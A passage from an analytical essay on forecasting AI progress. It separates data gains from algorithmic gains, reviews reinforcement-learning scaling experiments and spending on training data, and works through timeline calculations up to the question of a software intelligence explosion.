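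Part of that gain comes from longer answers. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggests that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These gains multiply, so a total gain of 10x would be about 3x from each. The article calls the whole gain algorithmic, but OpenAI trained o1 on problems with automatic graders. By the test for classifying improvements, the training part is a joint gain from the method, the problems and the graders.

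A gain of 10 from one new technique also isn't a yearly rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that performance jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models, then improved roughly two to three times faster than before. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated using the trend alone. Anson Ho's 2026 article for Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure for post-training, a factor of 3 from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it.

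### Better methods on the same problems

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on the same set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. They fitted each run with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the pass rate on held-out problems after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B sets how steeply the rate climbs.

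Some changes raised A, the ceiling on the pass rate. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This kind of improvement has no single compute multiplier, because the extra compute the old method needs depends on the target pass rate. The old method can reach 0.50 with more compute than the new one needs, but it can't reach 0.55 with any amount.

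The effects of the same changes seemed much smaller once Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe. Reverting any one of them barely changed the performance ceiling and mostly made training less efficient. A forecaster who added up the separate improvements would therefore overstate the contribution of methods, much as in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of more or better training problems to future work.

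### Experiments that vary the tasks

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, took up that question. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and changed one quantity at a time over a 32-fold range: the number of environments, the number of tasks, or the number of attempts at each task. They converted the success rate p into a loss, L = −ln p, and fitted

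L = K·D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the quantity they varied and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the loss that more environments can remove. The corresponding figures are 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

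Adding unfamiliar code repositories, apps or websites helped much more (an exponent of 0.44) than adding new problems inside the same repository and test setup (0.07). Adding tasks had almost no effect when the model had few environments to practise in.

He and colleagues also converted part of this into compute. Dividing a fixed budget well between environments, tasks and attempts was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of sampling more attempts, which is a small compute multiplier from a data decision. The exponents stayed nearly the same when they replaced GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, with an older method called PPO. The value of more environments therefore doesn't depend much on which of the two a developer uses, but we can't tell from this result how much either method contributes to the success rate.

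An experiment has to vary both the data and the algorithm to compare their contributions. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic counting problems. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's own correct attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 held-out problems, on which the model scored 67.3% before training with either method.

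| Method | 100 easy problems | 100 problems of mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct attempts | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% |

Changing both the method and the problems adds 12.9 points. Averaged over the two possible orders, about two-thirds of that comes from the method, the reverse of Patel and Han's result for pretraining. But the two sets of problems came from the same generator and differed only in difficulty, a much smaller change than going from OpenWebText to a modern corpus. The simpler method was also weak, since it didn't clearly improve on the untrained model. On a third set of problems, GRPO beat the simpler method by 10.9 points, and repeating the simpler method for three rounds with fresh attempts closed 3.2 points of that gap. With GRPO, the benefit of mixing problems of different difficulty was within the variation between runs.

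Chaudhry's control runs show how much such a split depends on what the researcher compares. With GRPO and the mixed problems held fixed, rewarding correct answers gave 78.7%, rewarding any answer in the right format gave 63.7%, and random rewards gave 47.7%. Graders count as data, so comparing correct-answer rewards with random ones makes data worth 31 points, more than three times as much as the method. But no developer would choose random rewards, and a useful swap experiment needs old tasks and graders that developers really used, along with a complete old recipe.

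More realistic changes to graders have smaller effects. *Genesis* (2026) trained models to reason about images and compared two ways of grading them, with the same data, optimizer and compute. Grading answers against a detailed rubric, instead of only checking the result, raised scores on every benchmark, by up to 2.2 points on a logic test. *Genesis* also compared two reinforcement learning methods on a smaller model, using the rubric for both, and neither was better overall.

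Choosing more cleverly among existing problems seems to add little. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) started from 15,000 problems in mathematics, logic and science and compared 13 configurations, most of which used a special policy to select, weight or mix the training data. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised average accuracy by 7.76 points, and none of the special policies reliably beat it over 12 repeated runs. Together with the findings of He and colleagues, this suggests that developers gain more from building new training environments than from refining how they use the problems they already have.

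The same tasks can also improve a model by very different amounts depending on the training method. *Agent-R²* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on office work. About 3,000 demonstrations from a stronger model raised its score from 32.4 to 45.3. Another 1,000 demonstrations brought it only to 45.5, but reinforcement learning on those same 1,000 tasks brought it to 51.0. It is fair to credit the method for this larger gain, since the tasks were the same, but reinforcement learning still needed tasks and a way to score the model's attempts at them.

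None of these experiments compares task sets from different years, say 2024 and 2026, using the methods of both years, and there seems to be no public experiment that does this for large models. People who argue about the role of data at the leading companies therefore rely on spending, how fast followers catch up, and comparisons between released models.

### What spending can show

Mercor recruits experts to write tasks and grade answers for AI developers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. These figures come second-hand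 from a leaked financial document.

Mercor is only one supplier. Another, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Ho's article for Epoch AI, which also says that OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including environments. Greenblatt's earlier estimate was that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, which would make data 5% to 9% of their combined spending on compute and data. Data's share is probably higher within reinforcement learning, because the price of a typical task is between one-twelfth and nearly all of what developers spend on compute for it.

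Data's share of the budget is useful only for estimating the effect of small changes in spending. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on data brings about as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. Adding a tenth to data spending that makes up 5% of the budget then does about as much good as putting another 0.5% of the budget into compute. The share doesn't show what would happen without the data, or how much progress the company owes to data it has already bought, so a share of 5% to 9% doesn't mean that data causes 5% to 9% of progress.

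The accounts also record much of the work on data under other headings. The costs of testing filters and having models write tasks appear as compute and salaries. Even money paid to a data supplier can be spent on compute. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, which presumably exclude contractors' pay.

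Growth in spending is slightly more informative than its level. If purchases of expert data rose much faster than other inputs, they would be a better candidate for explaining faster progress. Mercor's 70% growth is rapid, but training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and one supplier can grow by taking customers from others. Mercor's account of what holds progress back also matches its commercial interests. After Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July, Foody wrote that the constraint had shifted "to the environments themselves" (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

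### What fast catching up can show

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Developers who are behind can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but those answers don't reveal its hyperparameters or small changes to its architecture. Patel argues that if those hidden details drove most progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

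Distillation copies the result of every improvement, whatever its source. Suppose a leader keeps its data fixed and finds a much better optimizer. Its model gives better answers, and a follower that trains on those answers catches up through data, even though the leader's gain was entirely algorithmic. Fast catching up shows that outputs are easy to copy, but it is compatible with almost any split of the leader's own progress between data and algorithms.

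Developers also learn training methods in other ways. DeepSeek, for example, published its method for R1. Khatri and colleagues combined techniques that others had already published into a recipe that outperformed the published recipes they compared it with. Employees who change companies can bring unpublished methods with them, though nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes. Ho, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, also notes that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers keep up.

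Followers can buy data as well as copy it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win clients including Chinese model developers. Such purchases would fit Patel's view that data matters, but they would also make a short lag weaker evidence of distillation.

A better version of the argument would compare how long followers take to match models that the public can query with how long they take to match models that it can't. If the second lag is much longer, copying outputs is probably important. If the lags are similar, published methods, hired staff and purchased data become more likely explanations for how followers catch up. Neither result would show how the leader made its gains.

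### Qwen3 and Llama 2

Beren Millidge's main example avoids this problem by comparing two finished models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Millidge describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and, more importantly, closer to the skills that people measure, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

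Llama 2 and Qwen3 differ in more than the quality of their training text. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 took about 20 times as much pretraining compute as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so part of the gain comes from scaling. Alibaba also added reinforcement learning for reasoning, trained its smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, and let the models generate long reasoning before answering. The largest Qwen3 models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which Llama 2 lacks.

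Millidge claims that these differences don't fully explain the gap between the models, and that a model trained on unlimited text of the kind used for Llama 2 would still need vastly more compute to match Qwen3. This may well be right, especially for mathematics. But nobody has published a run of Llama 2's recipe on Qwen3's data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to data.

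Controlled experiments support a narrower version of the claim. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama models responded to reinforcement learning differently from Qwen models, but that their behaviour came to resemble Qwen's after further pretraining on mathematics. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of text. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the later gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did.

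A gain that appears during post-training may depend on text in the model's pretraining data. A forecaster who credits the whole gain to the reinforcement learning method would miss the text's contribution, and one who combines a full pretraining multiplier for that text with a full post-training multiplier might count the text's effect twice.

### Greenblatt's spending cap

Ryan Greenblatt gave a direct estimate in 2026, after the interview with Patel. Greenblatt thinks AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on human experts to make or label individual pieces of data. The cap would not apply to research into filtering, mixing or generating data.

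It also leaves a lot of data, since $100 million buys between 50,000 and 500,000 tasks a year at typical prices. A company could spend the money it saved on researchers and compute.

Greenblatt gives several reasons for the estimate. Spending on human-made data is low compared with spending on researchers and especially on compute for experiments, and it isn't growing that fast. AI systems are unusually good at speeding up data production, which Greenblatt expects to continue. Labelling usually requires good judgment more than knowledge the model lacks. Skills also transfer, and Greenblatt notes that Anthropic doesn't appear to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

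The last reason is weaker than it looks, because work in mathematics and much of computer security can easily be checked automatically. Success in those fields is weak evidence of success in law or medicine, where a grader has to judge the quality of an argument or a treatment plan. Surge AI's finding that training on office tasks improved software engineering is better evidence of transfer, although the office tasks may have required experts. The 25% figure is a judgment with no published calculation behind it.

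That amount is still large enough to matter. If software progress were a factor of 10 a year and slowed by the full 25% on a logarithmic scale, the yearly factor would fall to 5.6, and the gain over three years would fall from a factor of 1,000 to about 180.

Patel and Greenblatt can both be mostly right, because they mean different things by "data". Patel includes the compute that models spend on generating and grading attempts, along with better filters and purchased expertise. Greenblatt's cap affects only the purchases. Suppose, for illustration, that data in Patel's sense provides 60% of progress and that purchases account for a third of this. Most progress would then come from data, but losing every purchase would slow progress by 20%.

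Patel and Greenblatt still disagree about how far a company could replace the experts. A model has to succeed at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it, so Patel infers that developers need expert demonstrations "in every single field and skill". Greenblatt expects AI-written tasks and transfer from other fields to cover much of that need. *Agent-R²* shows that a small model can learn office work from a stronger model's demonstrations, but the company with the strongest model has no better model to copy. A developer could test the disagreement in a field without automatic checks by training one strong model on expert-made tasks and an identical one on tasks that AI wrote and graded, then having independent experts judge the work of both.

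## Putting data and algorithms into a timeline forecast

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a particular ability, such as doing all of a company's programming. Most models estimate how much effective compute the ability requires, then project compute and software progress until together they reach that amount. The best-known models have no separate term for data progress.

### How existing models treat data

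Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a network comparable to the human brain, then lowered that requirement over time to allow for algorithmic progress. In a review of earlier models, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the report's median date for transformative AI as 2050. (The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.)

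Cotra's evidence on the rate of progress included Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction in training compute on ImageNet and the speedup of software for mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation problem. On fixed hardware, that software's solving time halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Neither result measures data progress, because the ImageNet models all trained on the same photographs and the optimisation software needs no training data. Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that Cotra also lowered the rate because benchmarks can exaggerate progress. Ho adds that the 2050 date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

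Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, from 2023, multiplies projections of spending on the largest training run, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the product exceeds a compute requirement. Epoch AI set that requirement by using the Chinchilla loss formula to estimate how much compute it would take before people could no longer reliably tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. For algorithmic efficiency, it started with Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition, about 2.5× a year, and adjusted it for how well it might apply to other kinds of AI. The image recognition estimate can't capture improvements in text corpora, and the model sets no limit on how much text developers can find. With the default settings, the median date for transformative AI was 2029.

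Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE also model the feedback from AI doing research. Both multiply training compute by a single number for software efficiency, which therefore includes data progress. Davidson's model predicted 2040 when it came out. With newer figures for compute and software, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project's current model also has a single software term. In the group's summer 2026 update, Eli Lifland writes that the model implicitly treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress doubles in speed in the model, so does data progress, even if developers can't find enough experts or text. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make timelines a bit longer, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data.

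A forecast that uses a rate of progress measured on a fixed dataset will underestimate progress if developers are also improving their data. A rate measured on released models includes past gains from data, but extending it into the future assumes those gains will continue.

### The procedure

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* recommends modelling compute, algorithms and data as three terms. A forecaster can do this in six steps:

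1. Choose an ability and a way to measure it.
2. Find the total yearly software gain for that ability, noting which years and training stages it covers.
3. Take the logarithm of that gain and divide it between data and algorithms.
4. List what drives each part and what could limit it.
5. Project each part separately, then add the logarithms to get the growth in effective compute.
6. Report the date with and without a change in data progress, and the difference between them.

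If the rates stay constant, the time needed is

T = ln M / (c + a + d),

where M is the required increase in effective compute, and c, a and d are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for compute, algorithms and data. If the rates change, the forecaster adds up the logarithms year by year until they reach ln M.

The first two steps leave the most room for error. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two key uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

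METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also produces the measure of ability that many forecasts use. It rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A growth rate fitted to the easier range would be too high for longer time horizons.

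The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2× in summer 2026, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to about 20×. Going from 2× to 20× means the amount above 1 grows from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This extrapolation has no separate terms for compute, data or algorithms, so it works only if their combined effect continues as before.

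For the fourth step, it helps to divide data further, because web text, purchased tasks and AI-made data have different limits.

| Part | What drives it | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Investment and better chips | Chip production, energy and money |
| Algorithms | Researchers and compute for experiments | Fewer good ideas left; some gains need larger training runs |
| Selected web text | Research on filters and mixtures | A finite stock of human text |
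| Purchased tasks | Spending on experts | Quality control, and the need to cover skills separately |
| AI-made text and environments | Compute and stronger models | Faulty tasks and unreliable graders |

A forecast can cap progress from data with the same function that Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses to cap algorithmic progress. The function is L(1 − e^(−v/L)), where v is the uncapped multiplier and L is the largest possible multiplier. Suppose better selection of web text can give at most another factor of 10, and the uncapped multiplier grows 2.08× a year. After three years, the uncapped multiplier is 9.0 and the capped one is 5.9. After five years, they are 39 and 9.8.

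### A worked example

Suppose the chosen ability requires 1,000 times more effective compute than today's best models used. That is somewhat less than the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and the largest current pretraining runs. Compute grows 4× a year and software 3×, and data accounts for two-thirds of the software gain, measured in logarithms. That share is close to what Patel and Han's small experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* implies. Applying it here assumes that it also holds for much larger models and for post-training.

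The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so data gets 0.73 and algorithms get 0.37. These correspond to yearly factors of 2.08 and 1.44, which multiply to 3. Compute contributes ln 4, or 1.39. The time needed is

6.91 / (1.39 + 0.37 + 0.73) ≈ 2.8 years.

If data progress runs at half speed, its contribution falls from 0.73 to 0.37 and the time rises by about six months, to 3.3 years.

If limits on chips, energy or investment slow compute growth to 1.5× a year, compute contributes only 0.41. The time needed is then 4.6 years with data progress at full speed and 6.1 years at half speed, a difference of about 18 months.

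Separating data from algorithms matters more when compute growth slows, because data then accounts for a larger share of growth in effective compute. In this example, data provides 29% of that growth, measured in logs, when compute grows 4× a year, and 49% when it grows 1.5×.

The next table varies data's share of the software gain. With data progress at full speed, the forecast is 2.8 or 4.6 years regardless of that share.

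| Data's share | Compute 4×, data at half speed | Compute 4×, data stops | Compute 1.5×, data at half speed | Compute 1.5×, data stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | 5.2 years | 6.1 years |
| One-half | 3.1 years | 3.6 years | 5.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Two-thirds | 3.3 years | 3.9 years | 6.1 years | 9.0 years |
| Nine-tenths | 3.5 years | 4.6 years | 6.8 years | 13.4 years |

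The exact share has little effect on the forecast while compute grows quickly. Raising it from one-half to two-thirds moves the half-speed forecast by less than two months. The share matters a great deal if compute slows and data progress stops.

The forecast also depends on when data progress slows. If data's share is two-thirds and data progress stops after two years instead of immediately, the forecast is 3.1 years with fast compute growth and 7.1 years with slow growth. With fast growth, most of the thousandfold increase happens before data progress stops.

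Uncertainty about the total software rate can matter more than all of this. With compute growing 4× a year and data progress at full speed, a software factor of 2 a year gives a forecast of 3.3 years, while a factor of 10 gives 1.9 years. A forecaster who has time to improve only one input should usually choose the total software rate, unless they have a specific reason to expect data progress to slow.

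### Counting better environments twice

Forecasters sometimes extrapolate a trend and then add extra progress for an improvement they expect, such as better training environments. Ryan Greenblatt argued against this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025). He wrote that better environments had probably driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements were "already priced into the existing trend". He was responding to claims that companies were still training on poor environments and that capabilities would jump once they acquired good ones.

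A steady trend can be the sum of many advances that each seem exceptional to the people working on them. If developers ran out of such advances, progress would fall below the trend. Another advance of the usual size would therefore only keep progress on trend, and it would take a larger one to speed progress up.

In the worked example, a forecaster who expects better environments to contribute a factor of 1.5 a year might raise the software rate from 3 to 4.5, which shortens the forecast from 2.8 years to 2.4. But if better environments already contributed a factor of 1.3 to the original 3, the 1.5 should replace the 1.3. The correct rate is then 3 × 1.5/1.3, or about 3.5, and the forecast is 2.6 years.

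Whether a forecaster should add a bonus for reinforcement learning environments depends on the trend they start from. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress covers pretraining up to 2023 and includes no gains from these environments, so a forecaster who starts from it has to add them. A trend in coding ability fitted to models from 2024 and 2025 already includes those gains, so a bonus would count them twice.

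Greenblatt considered several objections. If companies had only recently begun to take environments seriously, they would be diverting effort from other work that was probably almost as useful. AI systems might build environments for their successors, but Greenblatt expected this to speed up progress gradually, since AI would help people build mediocre environments before it could build good ones alone. Greenblatt also expected little change from fixing botched training runs, because even a 4× gain in effective compute was only about half a year of progress. Greenblatt still thought a break in the trend was possible, and estimated that such breaks had happened about once a decade.

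Barnett and colleagues, who sell environments, had made the opposing case in June 2025. They argued that reinforcement learning resembled language modelling before GPT-3, when developers fine-tuned models for narrow tasks and the results generalised poorly. Training GPT-3 on a huge variety of text produced a model that could handle new tasks from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues expected similar generalisation from training across thousands of varied environments, which nobody had yet tried at sufficient scale.

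They estimated that matching the compute of the largest pretraining runs would take about 10,000 years' worth of tasks, comparable to the total labour behind a project like *Grand Theft Auto V*. To get enough tasks, they proposed having models recreate existing software from a detailed specification, with a grader that checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. If they are right, past trends don't include the main benefit of environments, so a forecast can add it without double counting.

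A forecaster can treat this possibility as a one-off gain and assign it a probability. A single tenfold gain would shorten the forecast in the worked example from 2.8 years to 1.9, or from 4.6 to 3.1 if compute grows slowly. Raising the yearly rate instead would assume a new jump every year.

### What has happened since 2025

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. In METR's original trend, they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same long-run rate after adding longer tasks. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth of about 10× a year.

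Progress looked faster still in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were long enough to distinguish the best models. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A four-month doubling time would have raised the horizon to 7.7 hours over those two and a half months, which is inside the interval, so the result doesn't show a jump beyond the recent trend.

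*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, and the doubling time in the original plot was four months.

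Greenblatt's broader forecast of steady progress looks too cautious. Greenblatt had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but in a 2026 Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, changed that forecast to decidedly faster. The reasons were a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining, and better scaffolding, the software that helps a model manage long tasks. Neither depends on a sudden improvement in environments.

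In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Their own model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance by November 2026. The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. AI systems also help build environments, so better environments could be part of the speed-up.

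Growth in reinforcement learning compute is another possible cause of the faster trend since 2024, and it can't continue at the same pace. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The AI Futures Project suggested in December 2025 that progress might slow for this reason, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who extends the 2024–2025 rate for a decade assumes something else will replace this temporary boost.

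It's unclear from public information whether a jump from environments is still to come. SWE-Universe, one of the largest public collections, has about 800,000 tasks. Each task would have to take a person more than 100 hours for the collection to amount to 10,000 years of work. The leading companies may have many more tasks, but they don't publish their totals. For now, a forecaster should use a recent trend that already includes environments, add only the improvement expected beyond that trend, and treat a large jump as a separate scenario.

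### Data made with compute

The formula adds compute and data as if they were independent, but developers increasingly use compute to make data. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks predicts that this dependence will grow, because AI systems will have to spend scarce compute thinking at length to improve on data from human experts.

Suppose half of the data gain in the worked example comes from data made with compute, and this half slows in proportion to the logarithm of compute growth. Cutting compute growth from 4× to 1.5× then also lowers data's contribution from 0.73 to 0.47. The forecast becomes 5.5 years instead of 4.6, even though the supply of human text and experts is unchanged. If half of the algorithmic gain depends on compute growth in the same way, as some scale-dependent gains do, the forecast becomes 6.2 years.

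A forecast also has to count the compute spent on making data. If a developer spends a fifth of a fixed compute budget on generating text, and the text gives a multiplier of 1.5 in the training run that uses the other four-fifths, the net multiplier is 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If the developer can reuse the text in several training runs, the compute spent on generating it is lower per run.

### Environments that lose their value

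Models learn less from an environment as they master its tasks, and an environment can also become outdated when the work it imitates changes. Davidson expects human-built environments for AI research to become less helpful once AI systems invent new ways of organising that research. Similarly, Greenblatt says that methods for producing data are less likely than other algorithmic advances to help with models several years later.

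Old environments lose their value gradually. A newly pretrained model may still need them to learn what its predecessor could do, so developers can reuse them across training runs. But these environments do little to improve the model beyond that level.

A forecaster can treat environments as a stock that wears out:

Eₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)Eₜ + P,

where E is the number of environments that still teach the best models something, w is the share that stops doing so each year, and P is the number of new ones.

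Greenblatt suggested in 2025 that the leading companies could plausibly spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. If half of these stop being useful every year, a company has to spend $500 million a year to keep a million useful environments, and $1.5 billion to double the number in a year, compared with $1 billion if none wore out. If the company buys the same number every year, the useful stock levels off at P/w, the number bought each year divided by the fraction that wears out each year. Steady gains from environments therefore require either higher spending each year or falling prices.

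Nobody seems to have published an estimate of w. It should rise when models improve faster, because they master existing tasks sooner. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate should therefore expect environments to wear out faster. AI-built environments can offset this if they become cheap enough and their quality stays high on tasks hard enough to teach the best models.

### Tasks that models train for

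Because automatic graders work best in programming and mathematics, progress measured in those fields can overstate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three metrics that focus on programming and mathematics, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark whose setup differs from that of recent reinforcement learning. However, the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

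METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This evidence also counts against the strongest hopes for training environments, because the broad training that Barnett and colleagues described should help with unfamiliar tasks as well as checkable ones.

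For an ability that requires judgment, a forecaster can discount the data gains from checkable tasks. If only half of the data gain in the worked example carries over, the forecast is 3.3 years instead of 2.8, the same as if data progress were half as fast. The size of the discount should be based on tests of kinds of work that the developer didn't train for. New problems in a familiar format aren't enough, because a model may have learned the format.

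## How the split changes forecasts of automated AI research

The worked example assumed that software improves at a steady rate. Once AI systems do much of the research, the rate also depends on how capable they are, because better software makes them better researchers. Some forecasters expect this feedback to cause a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which software progress keeps accelerating with little growth in compute. Data matters here because people now supply much of the best training material, and AI systems would have to keep improving it after surpassing those people.

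### Returns to research

The strength of the feedback depends on r, the returns to research. Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's newsletter that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do in a month. To double efficiency again, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the work now goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

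2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the result for two illustrative values of r when the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.9 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 4.0 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth | 3.3 months | 14.6 months |
| Fifth | 2.7 months | 19.7 months |
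| Total | 21 months | 59 months |

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. If half of that efficiency growth, measured in logarithms, appeared only because training runs were getting larger, the same research at constant compute would have achieved half as much, and an estimate of 1.4 could easily fall to 0.7. Tom Davidson accepts in Forethought's September 2026 essay that this dependence on larger training runs could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion, but he classifies it as a compute bottleneck rather than a data bottleneck.

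Another correction raises r. Ho notes that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and that they assume software progress of only 3× a year. With Ho's preferred figure of 10× and the same research effort, r would roughly double, since ln 10 / ln 3 is about 2.1. The two corrections nearly cancel out. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year.

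Research also needs compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. If experiments account for two-thirds of research output and the compute for them can't grow, extra AI labour acts only on the remaining third. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

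The split between data and algorithms matters because the two parts of r can change separately. If the same research effort improves both, their exponents add. In the worked example, r is 1.4 and data accounts for two-thirds of the gain, so data contributes 0.93 and algorithms 0.47. If only the algorithmic part depends on growing compute, and holding compute constant halves it, r falls to 1.17 and progress still accelerates. If the data part halves instead, r falls to 0.93 and each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last.

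Ho suggests that better environments alone might drive an intelligence explosion. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. But the value of a data filter can also change with scale, so forecasters can't assume that compute won't limit data progress.

### Davidson's analysis by phase

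Davidson divides the future into three phases and asks in each whether the quantity, quality or coverage of data would hold AI back.

Davidson considers a significant delay plausible while developers are still automating AI research. Limited text already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but little material showing how good researchers choose which experiments to run. If skills learned in one environment continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording researchers' screens.

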